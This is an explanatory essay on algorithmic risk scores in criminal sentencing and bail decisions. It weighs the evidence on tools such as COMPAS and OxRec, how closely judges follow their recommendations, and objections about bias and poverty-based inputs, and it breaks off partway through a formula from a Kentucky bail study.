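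Suppose a 21-year-old with one misdemeanour conviction, a pending charge and no other points has a total of 6. If his lawyer shows that a court had already dismissed the pending charge, the judge can subtract 3 points to get the correct total, 3. A lawyer could prove the same kind of mistake in a COMPAS report, but nobody in the courtroom could work out the corrected score.

Garrett and Rudin argue that openness doesn't have to reduce accuracy. They cite a rule that predicts rearrest within two years for three groups: people with more than three past crimes, men aged 18 to 20, and people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past crimes. It performed about as well as COMPAS. Garrett also argues that the Constitution requires the government to give people meaningful notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away their liberty, and that a black box gives no notice (Duke Law School, 2026).

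Some evidence suggests that judges respond to facts missing from the data, though it comes from bail decisions. Manchanda and colleagues studied more than 22,000 cases from Harris County, Texas, in which 21 magistrates decided whether to release people without requiring cash bail. For each magistrate, the researchers built many simple decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, to predict the rulings. They found that all the good trees got the ruling wrong in between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate.

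The researchers read the hearing records and arrest paperwork for a sample of these rulings. They traced every one to a mistake in the data or forms, charges from outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the data did not contain. Many rulings that look arbitrary in a court database may therefore have had a reason.

This is encouraging for the recourse argument, but the method could not detect errors that also misled the magistrate. If the database listed a warrant that never existed and the magistrate believed it, the ruling would probably fit the usual pattern and never enter the sample. Any correction may also depend on which magistrate hears the case. In matched cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time.

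The Dutch probation services also say that their algorithms are not decisive and act as a "mirror" for the officer who is preparing advice, as State Secretary Claudia van Bruggen (2026) reports in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend’*. This makes most sense if the officer forms a view before seeing the score. But Dutch officers saw the OxRec result first, and one who disagreed with it without knowing about the software's faults could easily have concluded that their own correct judgement was wrong.

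### What a general warning leaves out

The main objection to the advisory view is that judges cannot tell from a general warning which input is wrong in a particular case, or by how much. Wisconsin judges get the same five warnings whether the COMPAS score is accurate or not.

Suppose two defendants each have a risk score of 60%. One score is correct. The other should be 40%, but an officer entered a wrong answer. A judge who has read the warnings might take ten points off both and treat each defendant as a 50% risk. The first estimate is now ten points too low and the second is ten points too high. The total error is still twenty points, but half of it now falls on the defendant whose score was correct.

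A warning about the lack of local testing could in principle help more, because a formula developed on another population may be wrong in the same direction for nearly everyone. But the judge would need to know the direction and rough size of the error. Finding these for OxRec took a test on thousands of Dutch records.

Some mistakes are also so basic that a warning about statistics would not lead a judge to suspect them. Garrett and Rudin report that Broward County, Florida, apparently used the COMPAS parole scale for pretrial decisions for years, although COMPAS had a separate pretrial scale. They also cite the Virginia sentencing commission's 2021 finding that the value of the stolen goods was missing in 68% of larceny cases and the type of drug was missing in 49% of drug cases.

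The rule that a score must not determine the sentence helps less than it appears to. If it means that the score can never change the outcome, a correct score does no more good than a wrong one does harm. But the score must presumably be able to change the outcome in close cases if it is to divert anyone from prison, and in those cases a wrong score can change it too. Requiring independent reasons does not solve this, because a judge in a close case can usually find respectable reasons for either sentence.

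Defenders of the advisory view reply that finding the error is the defence lawyer's job. The Wisconsin Supreme Court pointed to the answers Loomis could check, and the Indiana Supreme Court said that a defendant could present contrary evidence or challenge how an officer carried out the assessment. This is a good reply when the defendant is likely to recognise the error, such as a wrong number of arrests.

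The defenders' reply is much weaker when the defence cannot see the relevant information. Malenchik complained that defence lawyers did not get the scoring sheets before the sentencing hearing, but the court thought it enough that they got the results. The list that Loomis received covered mainly his criminal history, although COMPAS also makes some use of facts such as criminal associates and drug use. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an expert may be able to inspect a secret formula only if a judge orders it, and under strict confidentiality terms. Rudin worked under such terms as an expert witness in a 2021 federal case about COMPAS. The reply is therefore strongest when the formula is public and there is a complete list of the defendant's answers, as Garrett and Rudin want.

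For their final say to be enough, judges have to notice an error in the score, or believe the lawyer who points it out, and know how much less weight the score then deserves. They also have to say accurately which information they relied on, since otherwise a higher court cannot tell whether a bad score affected the sentence.

That last assumption is hard to check even in the leading cases. Horne listed the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation, then later said they had made no difference. He may have been sincere both times, but people do not always know what influenced them. In *Malenchik*, the trial judge called the risk of reoffending "quite high" and went straight on to the words "according to the LSIR and the SASSI" (a screening test for substance dependence). The Indiana justices could not tell from the transcript's punctuation whether he was giving the source of his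 risk estimate or starting a new sentence about what Malenchik needed.

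## The view that judges should follow the recommendation more closely

A judge who never sees a risk score still relies on impressions that he may not be able to identify or correct. Some researchers therefore argue that critics should compare a flawed tool with real, fallible judges, and that judges should override recommendations less often.

*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), collects the evidence against relying on judges alone. In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted whether 960 defendants would reoffend. Their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what the defendants had done 20 years later (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Judges also react to things unrelated to the case. Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the Louisiana State University football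 team unexpectedly lost, and the effect was larger among judges who had studied there.

This doesn't prove that any particular tool does better. Under standard assumptions, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.6, which is about as good as Virginia's worksheet. Direct comparisons of people and formulas come mostly from experiments with members of the public. In one well-known experiment, participants predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such quick feedback either.

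### Similar crimes, different sentences

Another argument for closer adherence is that people who commit the same crime should not get very different sentences just because they came before different judges. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg, 2023) cites a Nebraska study in which one judge gave drug offenders prison sentences twice as long as a colleague's in similar cases.

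Vincent Chiao has proposed a machine-learning tool to narrow such gaps. It would be trained on a jurisdiction's past sentences and would show a judge what colleagues have typically given in similar cases. The judge could depart from that figure and would have to give reasons for the sentence. Unlike COMPAS and OxRec, which predict reoffending, the tool would predict judges' sentencing decisions.

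Ryberg, a philosopher at Roskilde University, objects that the typical sentence may be wrong. Suppose a crime deserves 12 months, but half the judges give 12 and the other half give 36. The tool reports the average, 24, and every judge imposes that. The sentences are now equal, but people who would have received the 12 months they deserved serve an extra year, and the total amount of undeserved prison time is the same as before. Many theorists who think punishment should match desert believe that courts now punish too harshly, so for them this case is realistic.

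Chiao's supporters could reply that equal treatment has some value even when the average is wrong. Ryberg accepts that this view is appealing, but says that nobody has worked out how to weigh equality against giving each person the right sentence. His argument assumes that every undeserved month is equally bad. Many people would probably think it worse for one person to serve 24 undeserved months than for two people to serve 12 each, and on that view the tool does help. His objection shows that consistency isn't enough to justify following a recommendation, but consistency may still have some value.

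Training the tool on ideal sentences instead would avoid the problem in theory, but judges would have to work out the right sentence for a huge number of past cases, and the results could conflict with the penalties the legislature has set.

### The New York bail simulation

The best-known evidence for following a formula comes from bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Its machine-learning model used each defendant's current charge, criminal record, past missed court dates and age. The model was built with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

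New York law required bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The model therefore predicted missed court dates, which the researchers call "crime" for convenience. The city already gave the judges a recommendation based on a six-item checklist.

The main difficulty was that nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court, which is known as the selective labels problem. The researchers dealt with it in stages.

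1. They trained the model on defendants whom judges had released, and tested it on separate cases. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, so they really were high-risk.
2. They then asked whether judges had simply chosen to tolerate high risks. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, the judge who hears a case depends largely on who is working, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9%, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had detained people in order of predicted risk, all the extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third did.
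3. They next simulated detaining more of the people whom the lenient judges had released. This required no guesswork, because the researchers knew which of these people had missed court. Detaining an extra 6.6 points in order of predicted risk would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. The stricter judges had achieved 9.9%.
4. Finally, they let the model choose everyone, which meant releasing some people whom judges had jailed. For these people, they filled in the rate at which released defendants with similar records had missed court.

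In this last simulation, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report these figures from the 2018 journal version, and the working paper's figures differ slightly.

The fourth step is the weakest, because judges may have jailed people for good reasons that the data do not contain. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested a worst case. For example, among 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 20%, a typical judge might release 60 and the most lenient judges 70. In the main simulation, 20% of the 40 jailed defendants, or 8 people, would have missed court. In the worst case, the 20% rate applies only to the 10 whom a lenient judge would have released, so 2 of them and all of the other 30 would have missed court, for a total of 32. Even then, the reduction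 in missed court dates was about 14%, more than half of the main estimate, and the reduction in detention was about 18%, a little under half.

The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Detaining people in the order given by this model's predictions worked better than the judges' actual decisions. When judges departed from their usual pattern, they were apparently reacting more to noise than to useful unrecorded facts. This result is probably the most direct support for limiting overrides, and it fits with the inconsistency among magistrates in Harris County.

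When Kleinberg and colleagues prevented the model from raising the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail above the judges' level, it kept almost all of its gains. They also found gains in data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties, but they could not compare strict and lenient judges there because the data did not identify the judges.

All these gains come from simulations on historical bail cases that assume judges always follow the model. The model was also more sophisticated than the checklists most courts use, although the researchers found that an ordinary statistical formula would have improved on the judges too, but by less.

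### Mistakes at the extremes

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test for whether a decision-maker's predictions are systematically wrong. A judge fails the test if no combination of consistent preferences and private information could explain the judge's choices.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants from the riskiest tenth, and 45% of them miss court. She also jails people of the same race and age group from the safest tenth, although the results of more lenient judges show that at most 20% of them would have missed court if released. A judge who accepts a 45% risk to keep someone out of jail has no reason to jail people whose risk is 20% or less, so she must be misjudging the risk of at least one group.

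In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases in the New York data. They found that 20% to 32% of these judges made systematic mistakes about who would miss court, depending on which characteristics they allowed to affect the judges' preferences. These figures are minimums, because a judge can pass the test and still make mistakes.

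The judges' largest mistakes all involved defendants in the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth, two groups they treated too much alike. No judge failed the test for defendants in the middle of the range. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a matching result from Rambachan's published paper. Replacing the judges' decisions only where they made systematic mistakes gave better results than the judges did, but replacing all their decisions gave mixed results that depended on how bad one thinks unnecessary detention is. These findings support following the recommendation when the risk is very low or very high more strongly than they support following it everywhere.

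The test depends on an assumption about what judges care about. If a judge releases a high-risk mother because jail would harm her children, and the data contain nothing about her family, the test could count a deliberate act of mercy as a prediction mistake.

### What New York's judges did with a newer tool

New York later gave its bail judges a better tool, which the city's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) started using in November 2019 (Peterson 2020, *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*). CJA's *Release Assessment* page states that the scoring is public and that people can inspect, challenge and correct an individual assessment. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who make the case for algorithms, had a stake in this one. They disclose that CJA supported the University of Chicago Crime Lab's work to build it.

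*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 bail decisions from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended releasing 88% of defendants without conditions. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of non-violent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases.

Judges often seemed to count the same fact twice. The tool already takes criminal record and unstable housing into account, yet judges were less likely to follow a recommendation for release when a defendant had a past conviction or no current address. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release without conditions, judges granted it to 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. About half of this gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

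Goh and colleagues want judges to treat the recommendation as a default and depart from it when a case has some unusual feature. They propose training and regular feedback, and think complete agreement is neither realistic nor necessary.

Their evidence has limits. They could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendations. They also point out that 90% of the defendants released in line with the tool's recommendation attended every court date, but this figure leaves out the people whom judges jailed despite the same recommendation, which is the selective labels problem again. New York law also requires judges to consider some factors that the tool does not include.

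Results elsewhere have also been modest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 22 studies in which risk tools were associated with small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment found no significant change in judges' error rates. The simulation for Virginia's sentencing worksheet was promising, but like the New York one, it assumed full compliance.

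These results should lower expectations of what a court gains by simply giving judges a score. They don't show whether following the recommendations more closely would help, because the judges in these studies were free to depart from them and often did.

### When a departure is not a mistake

These comparisons can prove only so much, because a judge who overrides a recommendation may have an aim other than reducing risk. This is called the omitted payoff problem. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly for this reason, and they also checked other outcomes that bail judges might care about. Deciding whom to detain by their risk of missing court would have cut rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for violent crimes by 15%.

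To check whether judges had aims that the data didn't measure, Kleinberg and colleagues used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which half of 16 judges were randomly given bail guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions moved closer to the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already achieving their own aims would have ignored the guidelines. The change is some evidence of earlier mistakes, but the judges may also have felt pressure to comply with official guidelines.

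Sentencing involves many more such aims, and Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be foolish to conclude from good predictions of reoffending that an algorithm can improve on sentences. Supporters of closer adherence can still argue that a judge should accept a well-tested estimate of risk and then explain which other aim justifies a different sentence. This would limit overrides only when judges think they can predict risk better than the algorithm.

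The difference between risk and blame matters for young defendants. They are more likely to reoffend, but courts often treat them as less to blame because they are more impulsive and more easily led. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) found that age alone could explain almost 60% of the variation in the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, substantially more than criminal history could.

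A 19-year-old may therefore get a "high risk" label largely because he is 19. A judge who doesn't know this could take the label as a sign of bad character, and punish him more for something that should reduce his blame. Stevenson and Slobogin want tools to show which factors contributed most to the score. With a public formula, a lawyer could also calculate what the score would be if the defendant were 40. The judge would still have to decide how much the defendant's youth should count for or against him, because a prediction can't settle that question. A legislature could set a rule for this in advance, but until it does, forbidding overrides would make judges follow whatever weight the tool gives to age.

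### One error repeated, or many different ones

Closer adherence also changes how errors spread. Suppose 100 defendants each have a true risk of 30%, and the policy is to give diversion to anyone below 35%. Without a tool, half the judges estimate the risk at 20% and grant diversion, while the other half estimate it at 40% and refuse, so 50 people are wrongly denied diversion.

If all the judges follow a tool with a software fault that adds 10 points to every score, the average error is still 10 points, but everyone scores 40% and all 100 miss out on diversion. The fault is also harder to notice, because a defence lawyer can't point to a similar client who got diversion, as they could if the judges disagreed.

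Ludwig and Mullainathan reply that algorithms are easier to fix than people. In the example, correcting one line of code would help all 100 defendants, but helping the other 50 would require finding and changing the habits of many judges. Judges can also err in the same direction. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research that attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants to racial discrimination.

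The New York simulation also partly answers the worry about bad data. It used real court records, which presumably contained the usual mistakes, and the model still did better than the judges. But a test like this cannot detect a fault that someone introduces when installing the tool, such as the swapped formulas in the Dutch OxRec software. Before asking judges to follow such a tool more closely, a court would need to test the installed software as well as the published formula.

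## The view that risk scores should stay out of sentencing

Some critics think even a flawless risk score has no place in sentencing, so testing the installed software would not satisfy them. Others object only to certain inputs, such as income, or to the quality of today's tools. Campaigns against risk scores often combine these objections, even though the remedies differ.

### Points for being poor

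In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), the law professor Sonja Starr accepts that judges will try to predict reoffending and that formulas might have some role in this. But she objects to using facts such as a defendant's sex, age, income, education, family or neighbourhood to help decide whether he goes to prison and for how long.

One of her examples is a score that Missouri put in its pre-sentence reports, on a scale from −8 ("poor") to 7 ("good"). An unemployed high school dropout scored three points lower than an employed high school graduate, and someone under 22 scored three points lower than someone over 45. A past prison term and a past escape from prison each lowered the score by one point. The type and severity of the current crime made no difference. A jobless 20-year-old dropout with a clean record could score no higher than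 1, which counted as "average". The worst possible criminal record lowered the score by eight points, compared with six for being young, jobless and without a diploma.

Other tools use similar facts. LSI-R counts a parent's criminal record against the defendant, COMPAS uses the defendant's high school grades, and OxRec includes income and a neighbourhood score.

Starr argues that a state could not openly tell judges to give poor people longer sentences, and that a formula which adds points for poverty does the same thing in scientific language. Her legal argument rests on equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified discrimination. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), the state cited studies linking unemployment to reoffending and argued that Bearden was a higher risk because he had recently lost his job. The US Supreme Court refused to let the state treat him as dangerous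 because he was poor. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court struck down an alcohol law that treated young men and young women differently, despite state figures suggesting that 2% of the men and 0.18% of the women drove drunk. She concludes that a true generalisation about a group does not justify treating one of its members worse.

Courts have not adopted this argument against risk scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of gender in COMPAS because it made the predictions more accurate, but Eric Loomis had based his challenge on due process, not equal protection.

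Defenders of prediction reply that group statistics matter in single cases. The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl imagined someone forced to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver holding five bullets and one holding a single bullet. The odds clearly matter even though there will be only one shot, and Starr would also choose the revolver with one bullet. But the number of bullets is all there is to know about a revolver's risk, whereas the facts in a risk tool leave most of the differences between people unexplained. The analogy also leaves out a defendant's right to fair treatment.

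She adds that a judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how the sentence would change the defendant's risk, which the scores don't measure. Suppose one man has a 60% risk of reoffending after either probation or a year in prison. Another has a 30% risk after probation, but he would lose his job if imprisoned, which would raise his risk to 45%. A judge relying on the scores would see the first man as the better candidate for prison, although prison would only keep him away from the public for the year. The scores also wouldn't show that prison would make the second man more dangerous.

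### Judges generalise too

Judges would still reason about groups without risk scores. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, points out that judges generalise from experience whenever they pass sentence, often without realising it. Expert witnesses also generalise. Sapir (2008), in *Against Prevention?*, observes that a psychiatrist who calls a prisoner dangerous because of a personality disorder is relying on how other people with that disorder have behaved.

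Starr replies that a judge can ask what unemployment means in a particular case, for instance whether the defendant has been looking for work, while a formula deducts the same points from every unemployed defendant. She also doubts that a score merely replaces a judge's rough guess about risk with a better one, because it may lead the judge to care more about risk and less about blame.

To test this, she asked 83 law students to sentence two fictional men for stealing $100,000 worth of jewellery. Robert, a married executive in a chain of jewellery stores, had stolen from the stores over time and replaced the jewels with fakes. William, an unemployed 21-year-old with a drinking problem, had seen an open display case and grabbed what he could. The two men had the same minor criminal record. All the students read these facts, but only some saw a risk score, which was low for Robert and moderate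 to high for William.

| | Longer sentence for Robert | Same sentence | Longer sentence for William |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 students without scores | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| 40 students with scores | 8 | 9 | 23 |

The scores shifted the average gap between the two sentences by about 20 months in Robert's favour. They added little to what the facts already suggested, so the most likely explanation is that they drew the students' attention to risk. Donohue calls this "philosophy anchoring", meaning that a precise-looking number makes the judge focus on a single aim of punishment, here keeping dangerous people locked up.

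The experiment was small, and Starr calls the results tentative. A real case file is much longer than four paragraphs, and experienced judges may be harder to sway than students. But if the effect is real, it weakens the common defence that a score only gives judges better information about something they already consider.

### What it costs to drop an input

If particular inputs are the problem, a simple remedy is to remove them and measure how much accuracy the tool loses. Starr relies mainly on a 1987 study by Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner, who added facts to a prediction model in stages. Chance alone would have predicted 57% of outcomes correctly. A few factors unrelated to race raised this to 60%, adding details of the crime raised it to 67%, and adding criminal history raised it to 70%. Adding demographic and other facts, including employment, education and marital status, left it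 at 70%. North Carolina's sentencing commission reported in 2009 that its own tool would lose little accuracy without race, gender and arrests that had not led to conviction.

The share of correct predictions can be a misleading measure, though less so here than when reoffending is rare. More importantly, both results are old and come from particular places. Age may also be harder to drop than employment or schooling, because scores such as the COMPAS violence score depend heavily on it. Still, the evidence suggests that a court could stop counting poverty against defendants with little loss of accuracy, and it could check this on its own data before deciding.

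The psychologist and law professor John Monahan has proposed a similar rule on different grounds. He would let sentencing tools use only facts that also bear on blame, which means past and present crimes. The score would then rest on what the defendant had done, but it would depend almost entirely on criminal records, which some critics consider the main problem.

### Unequal records

Bernard Harcourt, a law professor who wrote *Against Prediction* (2007), thinks the criminal record is a stand-in for race. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2015), he argues that risk tools now measure little more than prior record, and that using them will therefore worsen the racial imbalance in American prisons. He also expects a "ratchet effect". Suppose a high score adds a year to a young man's prison term. The man comes out with a longer prison history and worse job prospects, and both could raise his score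 if a court sentences him again.

Reformers who support risk scores often hope to use them to release low-risk prisoners early. Harcourt's 2010 version of *Risk as a Proxy for Race* instead proposes sending fewer people to prison, because he thinks new admissions did more than long sentences to fill American prisons.

The law professor Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), shares much of this diagnosis but not the conclusion. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the years the data cover, any accurate method will predict more arrests of Black people in future. Removing inputs that correlate with race can't prevent this without making the predictions less accurate, because the inequality is in the arrests themselves.

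Adjusting the results creates a different unfairness. To equalise error rates between two racial groups, a court might have to label white defendants "high risk" from a 15% chance of rearrest and Black defendants from 25%. A person with a 20% chance would then be labelled high risk only if he were white. Mayson also cites an estimate by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, which uses the Broward County data and so concerns pretrial decisions. They found that equalising the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk would raise violent crime by 7% if the number of people in jail stayed the same.

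Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object to how such estimates measure what is lost by making a tool fairer. The estimates judge accuracy against the tool's existing target, but choosing that target was itself a value judgement. A tool that predicts any arrest treats an arrest for shoplifting like one for armed robbery. A tool that predicts violent crime leaves out fraud, and its designers must still decide whether burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving counts as violent. These choices affect who looks dangerous, and the designers make them before any judge sees the score. A judge who calls a defendant "dangerous" without a score also makes such choices, but need not say what the danger is.

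In 2018, more than a hundred civil rights organisations said that courts should not use risk tools before trial. Mayson opposes simply rejecting algorithms, mainly because judges without them will read the same criminal records and usually try to predict the same thing, with less consistency and with their own biases added. Researchers can measure a formula's racial effects, but they can't inspect a judge's thoughts. She compares abandoning the formula to swapping a precise mirror for a cloudy one. Even Harcourt seems to agree on this point. Sapir quotes him warning against a return to human prediction, which he calls "the hunch rather than the regression".

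Mayson's comparison works best if a formula replaces the judge's own prediction. At sentencing it usually doesn't, because the judge receives both the score and the full criminal record. She recognises that adding scores to a judge's own assessment could compound the racial effects of both. Evidence from bail suggests this risk is real, since New York's judges often seemed to count a past conviction twice. A judge who reads a long record and then a high score may treat them as two separate reasons for prison.

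Mayson would keep prediction only where the data fairly represent the crimes that matter. Where they do not, she thinks neither a formula nor a judge's guess can justify locking someone up. She credits Pennsylvania's sentencing commission with recognising such a limit when it concluded that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges scores for it. Where prediction is sound, she wants the state to respond to high risk with support rather than restraint wherever it can. The people at highest risk would then get help first, and unequal predictions would do much less harm.

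### A safeguard that reassures without checking

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a different argument against requiring human oversight. He argues that the requirement can make a faulty tool look acceptable even when the person overseeing it cannot check it. Officials can justify adopting the tool by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person when it fails.

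Something similar happened with OxRec. The Dutch probation services said that an officer always made the final assessment, but the officers had no way to spot the swapped formulas. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court relied on judges' discretion to make COMPAS acceptable, although Justice Abrahamson admitted that the court did not understand the tool.

Risk scores can also suit the judges who are supposed to check them. Harcourt writes that risk tools "protect political actors" and relieve decision-makers of responsibility. If an elected judge releases someone with a low score and he reoffends, she can point to the score. She would have more trouble explaining why she had released someone with a high score, so the pressure to follow a high score may be stronger than any instruction to treat it as advice.

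This is a strong objection to secret formulas, but a much weaker one to a formula whose scores the court can recalculate, such as New Mexico's bail scale. Even then, nobody in the courtroom can check whether the weights suit the local population. Green also questions whether improving the tools is the right goal. In *“Fair” Risk Assessments*, he doubts that technical definitions of fairness capture what is unfair about the tools, or that the tools are a good way to reform criminal justice.

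### Using scores only to keep people out of prison

A popular compromise lets a low score support diversion but never lets a high score lengthen a sentence. Virginia's worksheet for drug and property offenders works this way. If that limit holds, a wrong score can deny someone a chance of leniency but can't add years to their term.

Starr doubts that a rule allowing risk scores only to reduce sentences would work in practice. A judge who has seen a high score may find it hard to ignore. Hiding the score until the judge has chosen a provisional sentence might not help either, because the judge could set a higher one, expecting to reduce it later for low-risk defendants. Prosecutors can also calculate simple scores and push for longer terms when the result is high.

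Her deeper objection would remain even if the limit worked perfectly. Under a diversion rule based on the Missouri scale, the jobless 20-year-old dropout could never qualify as low risk, while an older graduate with a job could, despite a record. She also fears a political effect, because most better-off Americans already have little reason to worry about mass imprisonment and exempting more of them would give them even less.

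These are good reasons to choose the inputs carefully, but they don't show that diversion by score is worse than no diversion. If Virginia would otherwise have imprisoned everyone on its worksheet, the programme helps some of them and leaves the rest no worse off. If judges would have diverted some of them anyway, a bad score can send someone to prison who would have stayed out. Virginia's worksheet for larceny also includes age and gender, so a young man can miss diversion when an older woman with the same record gets it. A worksheet based only on past and present crimes would address most of Starr's objection, but not Harcourt's.

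### Which objections better data would answer

A California bill on pretrial detention prompted the Partnership on AI, an American body with more than 80 members, to publish a report in 2019. Legal Futures' *AI tools “too biased” for sentencing decisions* reports that a very large majority of contributors thought the tools of the time were "not ready" for decisions about locking people up. The Partnership set ten minimum requirements on matters such as accuracy, bias and transparency. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and justice campaign group, said that to his group's knowledge no American jurisdiction was close to meeting them.

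That judgement was about the tools of 2019, and "not ready" implies that a better tool might one day be ready. Later findings give little sign that the problems have gone away. In 2022, Fazel and colleagues still found very little evidence on calibration, and the OxRec software was still faulty in 2025. But many contributors to the Partnership's report went further and said that only an individual hearing before a judge should inform a decision to detain someone, an objection that better tools would not resolve.

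If a country recorded every crime accurately, whoever committed it, the complaint about distorted arrest data would disappear, along with most of the technical objections. But racial gaps in the scores could remain if poverty and past discrimination had made some groups more likely to offend. Eidelson (2021) explains in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that a procedure that sorts people accurately will reproduce an existing unequal pattern, which a more random procedure would not. In that case, Mayson would change how the state responds to risk, and Starr would still object to raising a person's score for being poor.

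People who think a sentence should depend only on what the person did would object to risk scores even if the data were perfect. Harcourt complains in his book that predicting danger "has begun to colonize our theories of punishment", and some critics say that punishing people for future crimes would be wrong even if the state could foresee them with certainty. Sapir, a senior public defender in Israel when he reviewed the book, agrees with the objection but says it applies equally to a psychiatrist's opinion and to a judge's own sense that a defendant is dangerous. Anyone who holds this view consistently would have to bar judges from lengthening a sentence because of future risk, even without a score. Limiting retributivists, who let risk influence the sentence below the maximum the offender deserves, have no such objection in principle and must argue about how well courts measure the risk.

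## Whether judges rely on recommendations too much

Courts that allow risk scores expect judges to treat them as advice, but many critics predict that judges will defer to the scores. Researchers can test both predictions, though most tests so far come from bail hearings.

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following a recommendation when the information in front of the judge should have led to a different decision. A judge who follows a sound recommendation has made a good decision, even if she would have decided differently without it, so the most informative cases are those in which the recommendation was wrong.

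The rate at which judges agree with a tool is the most commonly reported figure, but it is a poor guide to whether they rely on the tool too much. Suppose 20 of a tool's 100 recommendations are wrong. One judge overrides those 20 and follows the rest. Another follows the 20 wrong ones but overrides 20 sound ones. Both agree with the tool 80% of the time, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 40.

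### Kentucky's new recommendations

The clearest evidence that a recommendation can change decisions by itself comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of them from 2011 to 2013. After an arrest, a pretrial officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions about the defendant and added up the points for a score from 0 to 24. The officer then phoned a judge, who could hear the defendant's risk level: low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge decided within a few minutes.

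In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require low- or moderate-risk defendants to post money to leave jail (money bail). It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The law did not change how risk was calculated, and judges could already learn a defendant's risk level. If they used the recommendation only as information about the defendant, the law should have made no difference. But before the law, judges spared 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants from money bail, and afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points. There was no similar change for high-risk defendants.

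Part of the rise may have happened because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To separate this from the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants with scores just above and just below the cutoff, since only those at 13 or below got the recommendation.

Even before the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because people just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is the effect of the recommendation, provided that judges had always used the risk levels.

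Judges probably hadn't always used the risk levels before the law. Albright checked this at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not, and estimated that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% gives an effect of the recommendation of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff avoided money bail, so the recommendation increased that share by 30 to 40%.

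A simpler check gave a similar result. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges need little help from a tool to see that such people are low-risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results also suggest how a wrong entry could affect someone's bail. In Kentucky's tool, a pending case added seven points, so an officer who recorded one by mistake would raise a score from 8 to 15. The defendant would then get a worse label and lose the recommendation.

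### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame, much as Harcourt said of risk tools in general. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky defendant, Keith White, who spent 83 days in jail in 2018 because he could not pay bail of $7,500. Nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if he had been released without bail.

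In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

*P*(misconduct) × *c*(misconduct) > *P*(jail) × *c*(jail)

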